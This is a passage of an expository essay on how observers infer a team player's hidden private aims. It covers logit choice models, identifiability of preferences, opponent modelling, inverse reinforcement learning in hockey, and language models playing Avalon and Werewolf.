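Suppose the carrier, his teammate and their coach vote on each call against a defender who covers the pass half the time. A pass scores 50% of the time and a shot 35%. If each voter's errors follow the logit rule with λ = 5, each votes for the pass with probability 68%, and the majority chooses it 76% of the time. The three therefore choose the worse action on about a quarter of attacks, even though they agree completely about what they want. With five voters, the majority chooses the pass 81% of the time.

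The voters also disagree. On 15% of attacks, or about one in five of those where the vote calls for a pass, the other two favour the pass but the carrier honestly thinks the shot is better. If he trusts his own judgement over the call, he deviates from the joint plan without any private incentive. He would do better to obey, because the majority is right more often than he is. But a defender watching him can't tell that he was trying to help.

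Larger teams are not always closer to the Nash equilibrium. *Essays in Behavioral Economics* (Zeidel, 2023), which includes the 2022 paper as a chapter, separates two effects of adding members. If the other side's behaviour is fixed, a larger team voting by majority is more likely to choose the better action. But the other side changes its behaviour in response, which can have the opposite effect. The voting rule also matters. In a prisoner's dilemma where a team defects only if two-thirds of its members vote for it, very large teams still cooperate about 10% of the time, although defecting is always better. In games like pass-or-shoot, where the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, large teams that vote by majority approach the equilibrium while their members split almost evenly on every vote, so a divided team may be playing very well.

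*Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which teams of five played a bluffing game. The first team knew whether it was strong or weak and could escalate or concede, and the second could then fight or back down. Some teams decided by majority, while others fought unless all five members voted against it. The usual equilibrium for games with hidden information fitted the results worse than assuming that second teams and weak first teams chose at random. A team equilibrium with a single λ fitted closely, and correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether teams would be more or less aggressive than the usual equilibrium implies. Teams also chose the better action, given how their opponents played, more often than individuals did.

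The 2025 paper uses the same equations as the 2022 paper, but it treats the random term as each member's private preferences, whereas the 2022 paper treated it mainly as an error of judgement. The good fit therefore supports the formula but does not show whether the members were mistaken or wanted different things. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note the same two interpretations for individual players, whose random term may be a miscalculation or a part of their utility that the analyst left out.

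### Two carriers who shoot equally often

Let *k* be the carrier's private bonus (no relation to the k in level-k), so that a goal of his own is worth 1 + *k* to him and a teammate's goal is worth 1. The earlier carrier, who valued his own goals at 1.5, had a bonus of 0.5. As before, the teammate adjusts in time when the carrier switches. If the defender covers the pass with probability *q* and the carrier knows it, the logit rule gives

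log-odds of shooting = λ(0.7*q* − 0.5) + λ*k*(0.2 + 0.3*q*).

When *q* is 5/7, the first term is zero and the log-odds are 0.414 × λ × *k*. A carrier without a bonus then shoots half the time however careful he is, so under this rule a higher rate is evidence of a private aim. But the rate depends only on the product of λ and *k*. A careless carrier with a large bonus (λ = 5, *k* = 0.5) and a careful one with a small bonus (λ = 10, *k* = 0.25) both shoot 74% of the time. Watching more attacks against the same defence would give a more precise estimate of the rate but would not separate λ from *k*.

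The carriers come apart when the defence changes.

| Defender | Careless, large bonus | Careful, small bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the pass 5/7 of the time | 74% | 74% |
| Always covers the pass | 90% | 96% |
| Always covers the shot | 12% | 1% |

If the defender always covers the shot, shooting is a serious mistake for both carriers, and the careless one makes it more often. The two rates also determine λ and *k* exactly. The 74% implies that λ*k* = 2.5. The 12% implies log-odds of −2, so −2 = −0.5λ + 0.2 × 2.5 and λ = 5.

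Twenty attacks would often be enough to tell these carriers apart. The careful one would have an 80% chance of taking no shots, and the careless one an 8% chance. But the attack would score on well over 60% of those attacks, and the trial works only if the carrier realises that the defence has changed. The defence would give up less by looking at his record against other teams, whose defenders cover the pass more or less often.

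Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, prove a general version of this result for zero-sum games in which both players follow the logit rule. Multiplying every payoff by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the players' behaviour unchanged, so an observer who does not know λ cannot tell careful players in a low-stakes game from careless players in a high-stakes game. Virk and colleagues show that, once the overall scale of the payoffs is known, the observed equilibrium determines both the payoffs and λ if and only if it supplies enough independent equations and the players are not choosing uniformly at random.

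Their theorem does not cover this game, because the carrier's bonus means it is no longer zero-sum, but the algebra of his own choices is the same. Setting the value of a teammate's goal at 1 fixes the scale and leaves two unknowns, λ and the value the carrier places on his own goals. His choices against one defence give one equation, and his choices against a second defence give another. If the observer gets the scale wrong, his estimate of λ will be wrong too, but he will still learn how much the carrier values his own goals relative to his teammate's, and the observer's forecasts will not change.

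### When the choice rule is wrong

All of this relies on the logit rule. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors for different actions can have different distributions, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, however often the players repeat it, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen.

The 74% is easy to reproduce this way. Against the defender who covers the pass 5/7 of the time, a pass and a shot are equally good for the team. Suppose a carrier with no bonus overrates the shot by 0.05 on 74% of attacks and underrates it by about 0.14 on the rest. He shoots 74% of the time, even though his errors average zero and he wants only a team goal. Haile and colleagues conclude that a close fit in one game is weak evidence, and that a useful test compares related games and limits how the errors may change between them.

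That limit matters in the example of the two carriers, which assumed that λ stays the same when the defence changes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems on people's stated preferences, argues against treating λ as fixed and lets the link between people's preferences and their choices vary with the context. A carrier could easily make more mistakes when a defender is close. If the careful carrier's λ falls from 10 to 4.4 whenever a defender steps in front of his shot, he will shoot 74% of the time in the first situation and 12% in the second. An observer who assumes a constant λ will mistake him for the careless carrier with twice the bonus.

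Other errors occur regardless of how much the player loses by making them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an AI model's preferences together with several kinds of error, including random lapses, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, and planning only one step ahead. It estimates them together because an error left out of the statistical model can be mistaken for a preference.

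This can happen to the careful carrier if his attention lapses on one attack in five and he picks at random. He then shoots 69% of the time against the mixed defence and 11% against a defender who always covers the shot. An observer who leaves lapses out of the model will infer that λ is about 5 and the bonus about 0.39, when they are really 10 and 0.25. Adding a third defence barely helps. If the defender always covers the pass, the observer will expect shots on 87.7% of attacks and the carrier will shoot on 87.0%, a difference that would take roughly 9,000 attacks to detect.

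Some explanations can't be told apart however the defender plays. An overconfident carrier with no bonus, who thinks each shot is 1.5 times as likely to score as it really is, values a shot as much as the carrier whose bonus makes a goal worth 1.5 times as much to him. If the two have the same λ, they shoot equally often against every defence. The short-sighted carrier who misses a third of the value of a pass also shoots as often as they do, if his λ is 7.5 and theirs is 5.

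An analyst can break such a tie by fixing one side of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the reward is known, as for a server who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the analyst can infer the player's beliefs from his choices. But the defender is trying to find out the reward, so he can't assume it. He needs a change that affects only the private reward. The NBA's heave rule was such a change, because it altered only the player's own record. A player who was merely overconfident or short-sighted would have had no reason to respond to it. A player breaking a record halfway through a match provides the same kind of test on a smaller scale.

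Zeidel used a private landmark in this way, studying round-number ratings in about 20 million online games of blitz chess. Players are more likely to stop for the day when their rating is just above a multiple of 100 than when it is just below. They might feel every point below the round number as a loss, or they might care only about whether they have reached it. Either preference would leave more players just above the number than just below, but as players approach it from below, the first would make them more likely to stop and the second less likely. The data fitted the second. That preference was stronger among better players and did not fade with experience, which suggests it is not a beginner's mistake.

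### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Each of these methods assumes something about how preferences become actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could do without any such assumption. They were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour.

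Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more or more varied data cannot help.

One might hope to exclude strange planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. For the carrier, these would be:

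- he wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does;
- he wants, in each situation, to do precisely what he does there;
- he wants the opposite, and always picks the worst action by his own lights.

The true explanation of a player's behaviour always has a counterpart of almost the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner. Judged by length, "the striker is trying to score" and "the striker is trying to miss but is very bad at it" explain the same goals equally well.

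The result has two weaknesses. First, it requires a "reasonable" programming language, one that can briefly express operations such as reversing a reward, and "reasonable" has no settled definition. Second, the further claim that the true explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational. Even without the conjecture, the theorem shows that simplicity fails to identify the true explanation. If the conjecture is also true, choosing the simplest explanation would favour a wrong one.

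This ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one of those, in which different rewards lead to the same best choices. Suppose a batter gets some pleasure from entering the nineties and loses the same amount on leaving them, whether he reaches 100, gets out or runs out of time. If he does not discount the future, the gain and loss always cancel, so he bats exactly as he would without them. A fielding captain does not need to know about these rewards, but does need to know whether a batter wants a century or is trying to avoid one.

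Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer must add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't learn these from watching behaviour alone. People share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. Everyone in a stadium assumes the striker would rather score than miss, and a defender who shares that assumption can dismiss the reversed explanation without any data.

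*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and gets the missing information by learning how people behave in tasks where the observer already knows what they want. Earlier researchers had estimated λ this way. A defender's analyst could study the carrier in situations where his private goals and the team's coincide, such as the last minute of a tied final. If his λ in those situations is 10, the analyst can calculate from the 74% shooting rate alone that his bonus is 0.25. The weak point is the assumption that he makes the same sort of errors when the goals diverge.

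The theorem is also less of a problem for a defender than for a machine that is trying to serve someone. The defender only has to predict the carrier, not satisfy his wishes, and all the explanations that fit a carrier's complete behaviour make the same predictions. But the defender has seen only part of that behaviour. A selfish carrier and an overconfident one may behave identically until the record is broken, and the defender has to decide which one he is facing to predict what the carrier will do afterwards.

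Wu and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion from stronger assumptions. They studied *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's utilities. If the follower always plays an exact best response, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game. But if the follower uses the logit rule, a leader with *n* actions needs to try only *n* strategies, provided the leader can see how often the follower chooses each response.

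An exact best response shows only which action is best, while the frequency of errors shows how much better it is. If the carriers with bonuses of 0.25 and 0.5 made no errors, both would always shoot against a defender who always covers the pass, and always pass against one who always covers the shot. They would differ only when the defender covered the pass between 47% and 58% of the time, so he would have to find that range by trial to tell them apart. If they make errors, they shoot at different rates against either of those simple defences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* finds the same contrast for agents that are still learning. An observer who knows only that an agent's average regret shrinks to zero can identify its preferred action in each situation but not the rest of the reward. If the agent follows a logit-type rule, the observer can estimate the whole reward, and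 the estimate improves the more often the agent has visited each situation.

Errors can even reveal how a player values an action that he should never take. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from the other whatever the leader does, so a perfect follower never chooses the first. If the follower does choose it when the leader has played his usual best strategy, the leader's payoff falls by 99. A follower with λ = 7.6, one of the laboratory estimates, would choose it about 32% of the time.

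This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Wu and colleagues assume a planner, which the theorem leaves unspecified. Their follower chooses by the logit rule, the leader knows λ, and the follower knows the leader's strategy and doesn't try to mislead him. They recover only the differences between the follower's utilities, because his choices depend only on those differences. They tested the method on artificial games. A leader who has the wrong λ will infer the wrong utilities. A defender who assumed λ = 7.6 for both carriers would infer from their shared 74% that each had a bonus of 0.33, which is too low for one and too high for the other.

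The method also works least well on the most careful players, because a very high λ makes errors so rare that the leader has almost none to count. For example, the careful carrier shoots about once in 91 attacks against a defender who always covers the shot. Wu and colleagues' estimates get worse as play approaches perfect rationality.

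## Opponent modelling: inferring what a player is playing for

The estimates of λ and the bonus treated the carrier as though he played alone. But his teammate hears the same code word, and where the teammate runs is often the best evidence of what the carrier was supposed to do. Anyone building an opponent model must therefore choose whether to describe the team, its members or the connection between them.

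### One model for the team or one for each player

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods for building opponent models, which can predict a player's goal as well as his next action. A defence could model the whole attack as a single player whose actions each combine a pass or shot with a run, model each attacker separately, or model the attackers together, taking into account that both act on the same call.

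To compare these, suppose the carrier shoots whenever he is told to and also on 39% of the calls to pass, which brings his shooting rate to the 74% of the earlier examples. His teammate obeys every call and commits to his run before he sees what the carrier does. The last column of the table shows how often each combination occurs. The other two columns show what a defence would predict if it had built its models on a loyal carrier, who shoots on four attacks in seven.

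| Carrier and teammate | Team as one player | Separate models | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes; teammate runs into space | 43% | 18% | 26% |
| Shoots; teammate drags a defender away | 57% | 33% | 57% |
| Shoots; teammate runs into space | 0% | 24% | 17% |
| Passes; teammate drags a defender away | 0% | 24% | 0% |

The model of the team as one player assigns zero probability to a shot while the teammate is running into space, so when one happens, the defence has to dismiss it as noise or conclude that the attack has a new play. Separate models overestimate how often the two attackers fail to match, putting it at 49% of attacks, because they leave out the code word. Compared with that prediction, a carrier who lets his teammate down on 17% of attacks looks, if anything, unusually well coordinated.

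Counting the combinations would reveal the 17%, but not who had left the plan. The same mismatch would arise if the call was to shoot and the teammate ran into space by mistake. To tell these cases apart, the defence needs a model in which each attacker can obey or disobey a shared call. A whole team has far too many joint actions for such a model to be manageable. Albrecht and Stone describe the compromise of splitting the team into small groups whose members' actions are closely related. Here the carrier and his teammate form one group, and the other attackers can be modelled separately.

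Programmers of robot soccer teams faced the same choice around 2000. Albrecht and Stone recount that in 2002 Riley and Veloso gave a simulated team a fixed set of opponent models. Each model predicted where every opposing player would be, given its starting position and the movement of the ball. The program updated the probability of each model as the opponents moved, then planned against the most probable one. With this method, a single player out of position lowers the probability of the correct model for its whole team. The designers had little reason to worry about that, because simulated players have no personal incentives, such as a record to break, that conflict with the team's strategy.

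### Types and Bayes' rule

In *type-based reasoning*, the observer starts with a list of types. Each type is a hypothesis about the player that gives a probability for every action he might take. The observer also gives each type a *prior*, its probability before the player acts. After each action, the observer applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each type's current probability by the probability that type gave to the action, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

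Suppose the defence starts with a probability of 0.2 that the carrier has a bonus and shoots 74% of the time. An expiring contract or a nearby milestone would be a reason to start higher. Otherwise, he follows the plan and shoots 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. If he shoots on the first attack, the probability that he has the bonus becomes

(0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.571) = 0.148 / 0.605 ≈ 0.24.

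If he passes, it falls to 0.13. The order of passes and shots doesn't matter, so after ten attacks the defence needs to know only how many shots he took.

| Shots in ten attacks | Probability of a bonus |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.77 |

A carrier who shoots on eight of ten attacks is still more likely to be loyal than selfish. Out of 1,000 carriers, 200 would have the bonus, and about 55 of them would shoot exactly eight times in ten. About 75 of the 800 loyal carriers would do the same. The defence's estimate of the chance that he shoots on the next attack rises only from 61% to 64%.

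The defence learns so little from ten attacks because the two types behave so similarly. If the carrier has the bonus, the defence will typically need about 70 attacks to become 95% sure of it, and he may not have the ball that many times in a month.

The defence would learn much more from other situations, such as an attack on which it knows the call, perhaps because the film shows the teammate sprinting into space for a pass that never came. Suppose a loyal carrier shoots on 5% of the calls to pass, because he mishears or panics, while a carrier with the bonus shoots on 39%. A single shot against the call then raises the probability that the carrier has a bonus from 0.2 to 0.66, which is higher than it would be after nine shots in ten attacks with the calls unknown.

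*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea in poker games between language models. Both players' cards were revealed after every hand, even when one player had folded, so that each model could learn its opponent's habits faster. A bet is much easier to interpret when you know the player's cards, just as a shot is much easier to interpret when you know the call.

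A broken play with no call, where the team's interest is obvious, is also informative. Suppose the teammate is alone in front of the goal, so that a pass scores 90% of the time and a shot 50%. Under the logit rule with λ = 5, a carrier with no bonus shoots 12% of the time, while one who values his own goals at 1.5 shoots 32% of the time. Observing one shot raises the probability that the carrier has a bonus from 0.20 to 0.40, about as much as the ten ordinary attacks did. Observing a pass lowers it only to 0.16, since even a carrier with the bonus usually passes.

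All of this assumes that the list of types is right. Suppose the carrier is loyal, but his teammate has a sore hamstring and the coach has started to call for a shot on 70% of attacks. That rate matches neither type on the list, but it is closer to the selfish type's 74% than to the loyal type's 57%. After enough attacks, the defence will be almost certain that an obedient player is selfish. Its forecasts will be only slightly off at first, because it expects shots on 74% of attacks instead of 70%. They will go wrong after he breaks his record, when the defence expects him to shoot less and he keeps shooting.

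Albrecht and Stone report a similar pattern in the research. In 2011, Barrett and colleagues found that a program could cooperate well with unfamiliar agents whose true types were missing from its list, as long as the list included similar enough types. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players' forecasts of each other will become accurate if their beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. Both results concern forecasts of behaviour, and neither guarantees that the observer has found the right motive.

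A type can depend on the whole history of the match, so it need not be a fixed shooting rate. For example, the defence could include a carrier who shoots 74% of the time until he breaks the record and 57% afterwards. Until the record falls, this type makes the same predictions as a carrier who always shoots 74% of the time, so nothing the carrier does before then can change their relative probability. The defence's forecast for the minutes after the record therefore depends on how it divided its prior probability between the two types.

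### Inferring who is cooperating with whom

A list of shooting rates also fails when circumstances change. If the attack loses a player to a red card, the figure of 74% no longer applies, but the carrier may be just as loyal or selfish as before. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, dealt with this by defining types according to who is planning with whom and then calculating the actions that follow. They call their representation *Composable Team Hierarchies*. It starts with simple players who ignore everyone else, for example by moving at random, and builds on them with three operations:

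- *joint planning* treats a group as one agent, finds the plan with the highest total reward for the group, and gives each member his part;
- *best response* finds what is best for one player when everyone else's behaviour is fixed;
- *replacement* takes the predicted behaviour of some players and makes it part of the environment, which leaves a smaller game for the rest.

The result of one operation can feed into another. Suppose there are three players, A, B and C. To describe an A who knows that the others are working against him, the observer first has B and C plan jointly against a simple version of A, then fixes B and C to that plan and finds A's best response. To describe a traitor, the observer has all three plan jointly, fixes A and B to their parts, and finds C's best response. The traitor is like a carrier who knows the play, expects his teammate to run it, and does what suits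 himself. The observer can add another layer, in which A expects C's betrayal and responds to it.

Each structure implies a value for every move in every position. Shum and colleagues turn these values into probabilities with the logit rule, using β for the rationality parameter. They then update the probability of each structure by Bayes' rule:

P(structure | moves) ∝ P(structure) × Π P(move at time *t* | position at time *t*, structure).

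The product runs over all the moves so far. This is the same calculation as for the two types of carrier, but the structures also give predictions for positions the observer has never seen.

They tested the method on a game in which three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment to catch it. The game ends with the first catch. Thirty-seven people watched nine hunts and, at three moments in each, rated how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating.

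The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. A single move was often enough for both the model and people to identify the team. In one hunt, B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C turned aside at the last moment for a hare. The model's probability that they were a team then fell quickly, as did people's ratings. When Shum and colleagues used only the most likely team structure instead of averaging over all of them, the correlation fell to 0.86 and the typical error rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

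The model gave more extreme answers than people did, and people changed their views more slowly. In one scene, people inferred sooner than the model that two hunters were together, perhaps because people start out expecting cooperation. The model started with equal probabilities for all structures, and it came closer to people's ratings in that scene when the researchers gave cooperation a higher prior.

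People also predicted each hunter's next move. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the full model's and 0.38 with those of a level-k model, in which every hunter responds to the others but nobody plans jointly. Modelling each player separately can therefore miss much of what people expect when they see the players as a team.

These figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, so a model that shared people's mistakes would score well. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to a player with a private incentive, because the hunters' interests hardly conflict. Two hunters who catch a stag get 10 points each, and a hunter who leaves them for a hare gets 1. He might leave because he doubts that the others will succeed, but not because a hare is worth more, whereas the carrier with a bonus gains by shooting.

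The method would also have trouble with the pass-or-shoot game. Joint planning produces a single best plan, breaking ties at random, so it cannot represent a team that mixes passes and shots and coordinates them with a secret signal. A second problem is that the calculations grow quickly with the number of players. Shum and colleagues had only three hunters and used hierarchies one level deep, which leaves out the A who anticipates a betrayal.

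### When the player is modelling the observer

A ball carrier who is watching the defender bases his choice on what he expects the defender to do. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) gives an example from robot soccer in which a pass may be the best choice only if the goalkeeper is about to move to block the shot and no defender will intercept the pass. An observer therefore has to know what the passer expected to judge whether a pass was generous.

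*Recursive* opponent models include these expectations. A carrier who values his own goals at 1.5 and expects the defender to cover the pass 5/7 of the time will shoot. A defender who foresees this covers the shot. But if the carrier expects the defender to cover the shot, he passes, because a pass is then worth 0.7 to him and a shot only 0.3. A loyal carrier with the same expectation would also pass, so the defender would be wrong to take the pass as a sign of loyalty.

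A player can therefore stop showing his private aim in his behaviour when he knows that his opponent suspects it. The defender learns most when the carrier thinks nobody expects him to be selfish.

In principle this reasoning never ends. Harsanyi avoided this problem in 1967 by assuming that each player's type comes from a distribution that everyone knows. That works well for calculating an equilibrium, but Albrecht and Stone consider it impractical for an agent that meets strangers. Most recursive methods stop after a fixed number of steps, as level-k models do.

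The *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, is the most general of these methods. A POMDP describes an agent who makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. The interactive version also treats the other agents' models as hidden. A defender using it would have beliefs about how tired the carrier is, whether he has a bonus, and what he believes about the defender. Each time the carrier acted, the defender would update all these beliefs together.

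The difficulty is the amount of computation. To choose an action, the defender must solve the carrier's decision problem for every type he might be, and each solution requires solving the defender's own problem as that carrier sees it. With three types at each of four levels, there are 81 chains of reasoning for a single opponent. However, deep reasoning may not help much. According to Albrecht and Stone, de Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play each other in games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors and found no significant benefit from going deeper than two levels.

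Players also have to guess how well their own teammates reason. Shum, in *Cooperate to Compete*, showed 20 people seven positions from a game of tag, with two chasers and one runner on a small grid, and asked them to choose a move for each player. Shum compared two models of these choices. In one, a chaser plans jointly with a partner who thinks as deeply as he does, and in the other, he expects his partner to think one step less. Both models covered the range of moves people chose, and Shum reports no numerical measure of fit to decide between them. In interviews, though, people said they couldn't trust a teammate to reason at their own level.

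A carrier may have the same doubt. If he thinks his teammate will misread the defence and run to the wrong place, he may shoot for the team's sake, though on film he would look like a player chasing a record.

### Learning what players value from records of play

An analyst can try to infer a player's aims from a long record of his actions, without listing types in advance. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for the reward that would make the observed behaviour a sensible way to play.

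Opponents also make a player's rewards harder to infer, because his behaviour depends on their rewards as well as his own. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) makes this point with a two-player soccer game on a small grid. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) tests the effect of ignoring the opponent's rewards. In a version where players could shoot from anywhere, a method that inferred one player's rewards from his actions alone mostly gave answers far from the true rewards. A method that considered both players' actions came much closer.

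Even a good estimate of a player's rewards may depend on what he believes as well as what he wants. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018), the reward for shooting from a given spot reflects the player's own belief about his chance of scoring, so overconfidence raises it just as a private bonus would.

Luo, Schulte and Poupart applied the method to the National Hockey League's 2018–19 season in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*. Their data covered 1,202 games, 979 players and about 4.5 million events, such as passes and shots. Each record gives the time, the place, the player with the puck and what he did, but not where the other players were. They described each situation by the score difference, the period, which side had more players on the ice, and which of six areas of the rink the puck was in.

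To learn one team's reward, they used the data to estimate how the other team behaves and treated that behaviour as part of the environment. They then swapped the teams and repeated the process. Since goals are too rare for the method to learn their importance, they also steered the learned reward towards one that counts only goals.

The learned rewards explained play much better than a reward for goals alone. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable the real sequences of play would be for a team pursuing each reward, so a lower score means a better fit. The reward for goals alone scored 185.0, the learned reward 53.9, and the combination of the two 49.5. They also ranked players by how much their actions added to the combined reward. For forwards, this ranking correlated at 0.91 with points (goals plus assists) over the season.

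Luo and colleagues learned only one reward function for a generic home team and another for a generic visiting team. In their model, a forward chasing a record has the same reward function as his linemates, so his private aim can appear only as a series of good or bad decisions. They suggest learning reward functions for individual teams and players in future work.

Their approach also treats professionals' actions as demonstrations of expert play. If many players share a selfish habit, the method will tend to learn that the habit is valuable. From basketball games played before the heave rule, it could have inferred that teams prefer to hold the ball as the clock runs out.

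*Scouting By Reward* (2026) fits a separate model to each professional esports player. According to the paper, an earlier soccer study by Rahimian and Toka learned rewards only for whole teams. For each player, *Scouting By Reward* trains a program to distinguish his actions from other people's, and uses the program's score as a stand-in for his reward. This helps a scout find someone with a similar style. It is less useful to a defender, because a high score means that an action is typical of the player, whether he did it for his team, for himself or out of habit.

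In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) inferred each driver's social value orientation, an angle that describes how someone weighs their own reward against other people's. They modelled traffic as a game, calculated how drivers with different angles would behave, and looked for the angle that best matched each driver's movements. On recorded highway traffic, including the angle reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%.

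An analyst could try the same thing with a carrier, but he would know much less about the carrier's private reward than about a driver's. He can fairly safely assume that a driver wants to make progress without crashing, so only the weight on others is unknown. With a carrier, both are unknown. Merging drivers also have no joint plan, so even an accurate angle would measure how considerate someone is, not whether he is doing what his team agreed.

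### Finding the player with a hidden aim

Some party games are entirely about this kind of inference, and researchers now use them to test language models. In Avalon, most players are good and a few are secretly evil. The players propose and vote on small teams to go on quests, and an evil team member can secretly make a quest fail. In Werewolf, the villagers try to identify and vote out the werewolves hidden among them.

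Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, give a small puzzle of this kind. Two of five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one of the two evil players, so Eve must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out.

Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built an agent called GRAIL, which combines a statistical model with a language model. The statistical model tracks the probability that each player is evil, based on the parties, votes, quest results and patterns learned from more than 100,000 human games. It also enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. The language model reads the conversation and indicates whether each probability should be higher, lower or unchanged. GRAIL supports a party only if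 every member is more likely good than evil.

The table shows how often a team of four good agents beat two evil ones over 20 games. ReCon is an earlier agent that prompts a language model several times each turn.

| Good team | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full size) | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
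| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL's lead over the full-size DeepSeek-R1 is only two games in 60, which could easily be luck, but GRAIL needs much less computation. Even when the researchers switched off the language model's judgements and used the smallest version of Llama 3.1 for conversation, GRAIL won 75% of its games. In games between programs, the votes and quest results evidently contain most of the information.

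They also had three agents and one person play as the good team against two human opponents, who did not know that any of the players were programs. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games, and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). GRAIL was less certain about people than about other programs, and what the players said mattered more. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than the language models they tested.

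Training can also make small models much better at inferring which side other players are on. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewarding models only for winning gave unstable results. In Werewolf, for example, the success rate reached 88% during training and then fell back to 38%. A win depends on so many statements and votes that the result gives little information about which of them were good. Rewarding models directly for identifying the hidden sides worked better. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf, and three other models with reported results in both games also improved.

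The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores, which measure accuracy in Avalon and a balance of missed wolves and false accusations in Werewolf. In a standard five-player game of Avalon, calling every player good would be right 60% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.55 shows no real skill. The change in how the model used evidence is more impressive.

| Stage of the game | Start of training | End of training |
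|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model did worse as the game went on, even though it had more evidence. After training, it generally did better as the evidence increased.

Both studies mostly used models well below the strongest available. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran about 31,000 games of Werewolf with leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. Each game had eight players, two of them werewolves. A model's win rate depends on its role and its teammates, so they estimated its skill in each role separately.

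An evil player in Avalon is much easier to model than a carrier with a bonus. The evil player wants the quests to fail throughout the game, and everyone knows how many evil players there are. The carrier wants his team to score but would prefer to do it himself. These two aims lead to the same action on most attacks, and the team may have no selfish player at all.

Werewolf could come closer to the carrier's problem, because a villager might protect himself at the expense of the village. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instructed their agents to put the team's victory above their own survival, which makes the results easier to interpret but removes the private incentive. An experimenter could give one villager a secret reward for surviving and see whether the other villagers or the werewolves notice.

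### Predicting the departure itself

None of these studies directly predicts departures from a team plan. The hockey study infers what a typical team values, the stag-hunt model infers who is cooperating, and the Avalon agents infer who belongs to which side. The soccer model by Ide and colleagues estimates the value of each player's options but does not track players across matches.

One obstacle is that the two main data sources described in *Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics*, lists of events and tracking data, don't include what the coach or captain called. An analyst can see that the carrier shot while his teammate ran into space, but has to guess which of them departed from the call. A team knows its own calls, so it could do this study on its own players and then apply what it learned to opponents.

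The study would also need a demanding baseline. The carrier who shoots on 39% of the calls to pass still obeys on 83% of all attacks, so a forecaster who always predicted obedience would be right 83% of the time without ever identifying a departure. A useful model has to identify the attacks on which departure is most likely and give accurate probabilities. When it gives a 40% chance of departure, the carrier should depart about 40% of the time.

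## Acting on the prediction, and what it risks

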